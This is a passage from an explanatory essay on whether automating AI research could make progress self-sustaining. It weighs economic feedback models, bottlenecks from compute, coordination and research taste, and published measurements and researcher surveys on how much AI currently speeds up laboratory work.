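Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt, and say one can also end when an algorithm reaches its natural ceiling. For example, if the low-level code that runs on the chips uses 50% of their capacity, improving it can at most double efficiency. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less in designing new network architectures.

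To keep progress accelerating after a spurt, AI would have to start improving whatever is then holding it back. A narrow system could therefore start an acceleration fairly easily but be unable to sustain it.

### Bottlenecks that may require broad ability

The case for generality is that AI research involves many different tasks. Epoch AI has divided the work of a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rated how far current AI automates each one. A narrow system might do many of these tasks well, but the others would limit the speed of research. If AI makes 90 hours of a 100-hour project instantaneous, the project still takes 10 hours, so research is at most ten times as fast. As those 10 hours make up more of the total, further gains in AI capability speed up research less, and b falls. In the example, the loop drops below the boundary when b falls below 1.

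The outcome depends on which abilities the last 10 hours require. Cunningham and colleagues mention "taste" (choosing problems worth solving) and "vision" (seeing where a field should go). Software can't score either quickly. Nor can it quickly judge whether a new model is more useful to people, which takes some understanding of what people do. A system trained only on measurable improvements might raise the scores but miss the most important changes.

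Coordination may also require broad ability. A laboratory with better algorithms can run more copies of its AI researcher, but the copies help only if they do different things. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a second copy of the same idea is worth almost nothing. He imagines trying to double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of today's engineers could do it, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

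Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research can usefully happen at once. Methods for dividing work and combining the results can raise this limit, and his conclusions depend on how fast they improve. The strong loop's feedback of 0.6 can illustrate his three cases:

- If the methods improve at least as fast as the amount of research effort, the feedback stays at 0.6 and nothing changes.
- If they improve more slowly, the feedback might fall to 0.55. Growth still accelerates, but a tenfold rise in A raises the growth rate by 12% instead of 26%.
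- If they improve only fast enough to keep the feedback at 0.5, growth is exponential. It may be much faster than before automation, but it doesn't go on accelerating.

AI systems could coordinate better without becoming more general. Copies of a model start with the same knowledge and can share files instantly, which Trammell thinks could allow a large one-time jump in how many can work together. But identical copies tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. A laboratory may need AI researchers with varied ways of thinking, which seems harder for a narrow system to provide.

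Other bottlenecks would hold back a general system just as much. Some experiments have steps that must happen in order, so even a brilliant researcher has to wait for them. Training compute, T, can be a limit too. Cunningham and colleagues imagine an extreme case in which algorithms help only in large training runs. Capability then equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further adds nothing. They add that researchers who couldn't get more compute might look for algorithms that suit small runs instead.

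Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* makes a stronger case for generality. It argues that most of a researcher's tasks require acting independently, handling several kinds of information and keeping track of a long project, as well as reasoning. By the time AI can do the whole job, the paper argues, it will be able to do most other jobs too. If that is right, full automation of AI research will arrive together with something close to general AI.

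But the condition doesn't require full automation. It holds the number of human researchers fixed and lets them keep working, so people could supply the taste and judgement while AI does the rest, as long as their time doesn't become the bottleneck. The system also has to handle dozens of tasks within AI research, but it doesn't have to be able to learn every occupation.

Money provides another route by which broad ability could matter. If better AI earns more revenue, its developer can buy more chips, and these raise capability again. Cunningham and colleagues add such economic loops to the reproduction number, using a general method from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). Suppose that in the laboratory with the weak loop a 1% rise in capability brings in 0.2% more revenue, all of which goes into computing power in the same proportion. Suppose also that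 a 1% rise in training compute raises capability by 0.5%, and that a 1% rise in compute for research raises new progress by 0.6%. The three loops add up as follows:

- The original loop through AI research contributes 0.8.
- Revenue spent on training compute contributes 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.
- Revenue spent on research compute contributes 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 0.12.

The sum is 1.02, so the economic loops take the laboratory just over the boundary. Customers pay for AI that is useful to them, and a system that could only improve algorithms might earn too little for the economic loops to have this effect. These loops are also slower, because data centres take time to build.

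A narrow system might eventually produce a general one. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI that only optimizes benchmark scores could discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while people use them. Generality would then be a result of the acceleration. But the narrow system would have to make this discovery before it ran out of easier improvements, and people would have to supply any taste or judgement it lacked.

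## What measurements say about the condition

A laboratory could measure the loop directly by holding its staff and chips fixed, giving its researchers a better AI, and recording how much faster they found new algorithms. Economists have almost no data of this kind, so they estimate the effect from published figures. The most complete estimate puts current AI below the boundary for self-sustaining acceleration, but other published values for one uncertain input would put it above.

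### How much one more point of capability has to help

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where record scores have recently risen by about 14 a year. They divide the loop into three links:

- *From research to better algorithms.* They take algorithmic efficiency to have tripled each year, and the laboratories' staff and chips to have tripled too. If efficiency grows as fast as research effort, a 1% rise in effort eventually raises efficiency by 1%. They call this ratio the return to research.
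- *From better algorithms to capability.* Models that use ten times as much training compute score about 15 points higher. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency is worth the same. A 1% gain then adds about 0.065 points.
- *From capability back to research.* They have almost no evidence about this link, so they work out how strong it would need to be.

If one extra point of capability raises research effort by 15%, efficiency eventually rises by about 15%, which adds roughly one more point of capability (15 × 0.065 ≈ 1). Each point then produces another, so the reproduction number is 1. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive.

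To see whether AI has been helping that much, Cunningham and colleagues start in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, studies had not shown conclusively that AI made engineers faster at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026 with its model Claude Mythos Preview, staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% per point, compounded, which corresponds to a reproduction number of a little under 0.6. At 15% per point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold.

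### Inputs that could change the answer

The fourfold gain is the easiest number to doubt, because staff were guessing at their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points.

Faster staff also don't speed up research in proportion, because experiments still need chips and time. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed. If that refers to the fourfold figure, its staff would have to work about 40 times as fast. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that working five times as fast would be enough. If progress rises as a fixed power of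 staff speed, a fourfold gain speeds up progress by about 30% on Anthropic's estimate and 80% on Redwood's. That is 2% or 4% per point, both well below 9%.

The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is just as uncertain, and the choice of estimate can change whether the condition is met. The table applies Cunningham and colleagues' formula to several of the published estimates they collect, with the other inputs held fixed.

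| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, leading models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (pretraining; their choice) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold (all stages of training) | 2.1 | 7% |

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before further training makes it more useful. If the tenfold estimate is right, the threshold falls to 7%, and a gain of 9% per point would exceed it. But another estimate, which covers all stages of training, is only 3.5-fold, and the 9% figure relies on the doubtful survey.

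Research effort may also be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Counting this growth would lower the estimated return to research and raise the threshold. The size of the change depends on how laboratories divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI, which they don't publish.

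### Reasons to think the loop is strengthening

Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time, versus 50% for Claude models released in 2025. The growth in OpenAI's use of coding agents also suggests that its researchers find them worth the chips they run on.

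The 9% figure is an average over 16 points, while the condition concerns the gain from the latest point. Suppose the first eight points multiplied staff productivity by 1.5 and the next eight multiplied it by a further 2.7. The total is still about fourfold, but the gain per point rises from 5% to 13%. A loop with a low average gain could therefore already be close to the threshold.

Volunteers compete to train NanoGPT, a small language model, as quickly as possible. METR used this task to compare what people and AI agents achieve for a given cost. Human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. The agents' result comes from a single run on one task. If it holds more widely, running more copies of the same AI for longer adds little, and the loop depends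 on the AI itself becoming more capable.

### Efficiency and capability as separate conditions

Cunningham and colleagues combine all research effort into one quantity. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this implies enough first-year computing students could replace an outstanding researcher. He treats research as a large set of tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

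Self-sustaining acceleration requires both AI capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever more quickly, but overall progress is still limited by how fast people finish theirs. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same chips still run the same number of AI workers, so there are fewer for each task.

Tadepalli expresses each requirement as a ratio that must exceed 1. For efficiency, he divides its growth rate by that of research staff. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold. These are 0.92 and 0.86 as continuous growth rates, so the ratio is 1.07.

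The ratio for capability is

ksg<sub>h</sub> / ((1 − σ)g<sub>R</sub>) = 3.45.

- g<sub>h</sub> is the growth rate of METR's time horizon, 1.93, which corresponds to a doubling every 131 days.
- s is the share of that growth that comes from better software rather than more training compute, 0.46.
- k describes how quickly work thins out as tasks get longer. At 1.31, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work.
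- σ describes how well progress on some tasks can make up for a lack of progress on others. At 0 it can't do so at all. Tadepalli uses 0.61, borrowed from a model of the whole economy.
- g<sub>R</sub> is the growth rate of research staff, 0.86.

Both ratios exceed 1, though the one for efficiency only barely does. Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of the inputs from ranges meant to cover the published evidence, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on the ranges and the model. More robustly, efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the combinations. Learning the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

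That growth rate is a weighted average of four estimates that differ widely. The one with the most weight is based on the falling price of running openly available models at a fixed score on a science test, and would give a ratio of 1.36 if used alone. Another, which includes only improvements that help small and large models equally, would give about 0.1 if used alone.

The capability ratio has a larger margin, but it depends on METR's tasks resembling AI research. Tadepalli estimates k from only 15 tasks longer than four hours. His fitted curve implies that a model with a 40-hour horizon, roughly what METR now reports for the best models, can do about 96% of research work. No laboratory claims anything close to that. He could reply that he uses only the horizon's growth rate, so it doesn't matter if the horizon on real research is ten times shorter, as long as it grows equally fast. Even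 if it grew a third as fast, the condition would still barely hold with his central figures.

Tadepalli's results look more favourable to an explosion than those of Cunningham and colleagues because they answer a different question. The two calibrations hardly disagree about the data, since Cunningham and colleagues' return to research, 1, measures nearly the same thing as Tadepalli's efficiency ratio of 1.07. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI now adds enough to research to sustain acceleration, while Tadepalli asks what happens in the long run if AI keeps taking over tasks at recent rates, until almost all the work that limits progress depends on it. Both results can therefore be right if the feedback loop is too weak today but strengthens as AI takes over more tasks.

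### Can more researchers replace experiments?

Tadepalli's model uses computing power only to run AI researchers. It leaves out the chips needed to test their ideas, and he names these chips as one of the biggest possible bottlenecks.

The supply of experiments matters because there could be so many AI researchers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher one working day, so the same chips could do the daily work of 20 million researchers. The estimate could be off by about a factor of ten in either direction, and it assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's models. But if those 20 million had to share the experiments that a few thousand people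 run now, most might have nothing useful to do.

Economists describe this with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a company replaces one input with another when prices change. If researchers become twice as expensive relative to computing power, a laboratory with an elasticity of 0 keeps the same amount of computing power per researcher, because it needs the two in fixed proportions. With an elasticity of 2.58, it uses six times as much computing power per researcher as before.

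The elasticity greatly affects how much AI researchers could achieve. Suppose a laboratory where people and experiments are equally important at first gets 100 times as many researchers but no more chips. In the standard formula, its research output rises about 35-fold if the elasticity is 2.58 and doesn't rise at all if it is 0.

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity from changes in the relative cost of researchers and computing power. Tadepalli reports that they got 2.58 when they counted all research compute, which would mean researchers could largely replace chips, but −0.10 when they counted experiments at the scale of the leading models. A negative value makes no economic sense here, but the margin of error includes zero, which would mean researchers could not replace chips at all.

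The answers differ because leading models keep getting bigger. If a laboratory's computing power and the size of its largest model both grow tenfold, it has ten times as much research compute but can run no more full-scale experiments than before. The right count depends on whether researchers have to test their ideas at full scale. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI might learn to do it better. But some improvements, such as the transformer, do little for small models and a lot for large ones, so small-scale tests could miss them. Chan and colleagues conclude that the available data aren't enough to settle the question.

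Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists that includes Whitfill and Wu, call the pair's findings inconclusive in their calibration. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. This would be expensive with people but cheaper with AI agents. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

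### What the laboratories report

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads. Its staff divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and used Anthropic's own models to rate how far AI had automated it. The share of work that Claude completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% or less early in 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic hasn't published the list of tasks or the individual ratings, so outsiders can't check which work the 26% covers.

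The condition depends on an elasticity, which is how much more research gets done when AI becomes more capable. Even a perfectly accurate share of the work done by AI doesn't measure this. Suppose that Claude's 26% took no staff time and that staff spent the hours they saved on the rest of the research. Going from 1% to 26% would then raise output by about a third. If capability rose by seven points in that half-year, as Epoch's trend suggests, the gain is about 4% per point, compared with the 15% that Cunningham and colleagues require.

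The true gain could be larger if Claude runs valuable experiments that nobody would have had time for, but it could also be smaller. One guess, from a Redwood Research post, is that engineers whose AI writes 90% of their code may be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. The share can also rise without any improvement in the AI, because staff have learned to trust it with more.

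Measurements of overall pace come closer to what the condition requires. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported finding no sustained doubling of its rate of progress. METR studied Anthropic's pace from August to October 2026, using internal data and staff interviews. According to a summary by Globaia, METR's central estimate was that the pace on well-specified tasks had doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, mostly through helping researchers rather than working alone. It would not have been surprised by a true speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times, so its estimate is compatible with Anthropic's finding.

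The pace of progress could double without acceleration having become self-sustaining, because laboratories have also been adding researchers and chips. When outside inputs grow steadily, a loop with a reproduction number of only 0.5 eventually doubles the rate of progress. METR's central estimate is therefore about what one would expect from a loop as weak as the one Cunningham and colleagues describe. The loop could be stronger if recent improvements haven't yet had their full effect.

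OpenAI's success rates for its research agents are harder to interpret. Naam reads the company's record on real research tasks as flat. If he is right that agents aren't improving at such work, Tadepalli's capability condition is in doubt, because it requires a horizon that keeps growing on research and not only on METR's tests. But the success rate could also stay flat while agents improve, because researchers give them harder jobs once they become reliable at easy ones. To tell which explanation is right, OpenAI would have to test old and new models on the same tasks.

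CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, finds that existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that nearly all of it comes from patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. Outsiders can look for indirect signs, such as the price of renting chips. The writer Benjamin Todd expects this price to rise if algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he thought this might be happening, but judged that AI had probably not made researchers productive enough to cause a large acceleration. Prices are a weak signal, since ordinary customer demand also raises them.

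The laboratories already have the figures that would help most. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency inside each company, the split of research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI, and the share of technical advances that AI produces.

### What AI researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from leading laboratories, universities and elsewhere. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

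The researchers disagreed about how hard it would be to get there. Those at the leading laboratories mostly saw a clear path through steady improvement, while those at universities more often expected to need new ideas. Laboratory staff attributed the difference partly to having watched earlier objections fail, though they also said that people who already believe in rapid progress often leave universities to join laboratories. Sceptics pointed out that laboratories have a reason to exaggerate because they want to impress investors. These explanations are all plausible, but we can't tell from them who is right.

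Eleven interviewees named computing power as a possible limit, and five named data. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell which were good. If they are right, an AI that runs experiments quickly could still waste most of its computing power on bad ideas.

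The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before most of the growth in AI-led research. One interviewee guessed that a 40-hour time horizon was about five doublings away, and METR reported horizons of roughly that length 14 months later. The sample also leans towards people with an interest in the subject. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations. They used Claude to classify some of the answers.

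The September 2026 article by Chan and colleagues has 22 contributors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They write that some tentative extrapolations project that AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. These extrapolations are based on METR's time horizon, which they say has doubled about every three months since 2024.

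The arithmetic works even with slightly slower growth. A horizon of one working week in November 2026 that doubles every 3.6 months reaches about 39 weeks by mid-2028. But a model with that horizon would still succeed only half the time on tasks of that length, and a research project that takes months involves judgement and unwritten context, which METR's tasks largely leave out. The extrapolation also assumes that the horizon doubles five more times, to a length far beyond that of nearly all the tasks METR has used.

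Chan and colleagues also estimate what would happen after full automation. They average three estimates of how research effort turns into progress and find that each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as today. The calculation leaves out limits on computing power and data. For two of the three estimates, the range of uncertainty includes returns too low for progress to accelerate. All three are based on years when computing power was growing quickly, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the progress credited to research may have come from the extra chips.

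They write that AI has not yet crossed the boundary but that newer systems are probably getting close. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so their agreement is not independent evidence.
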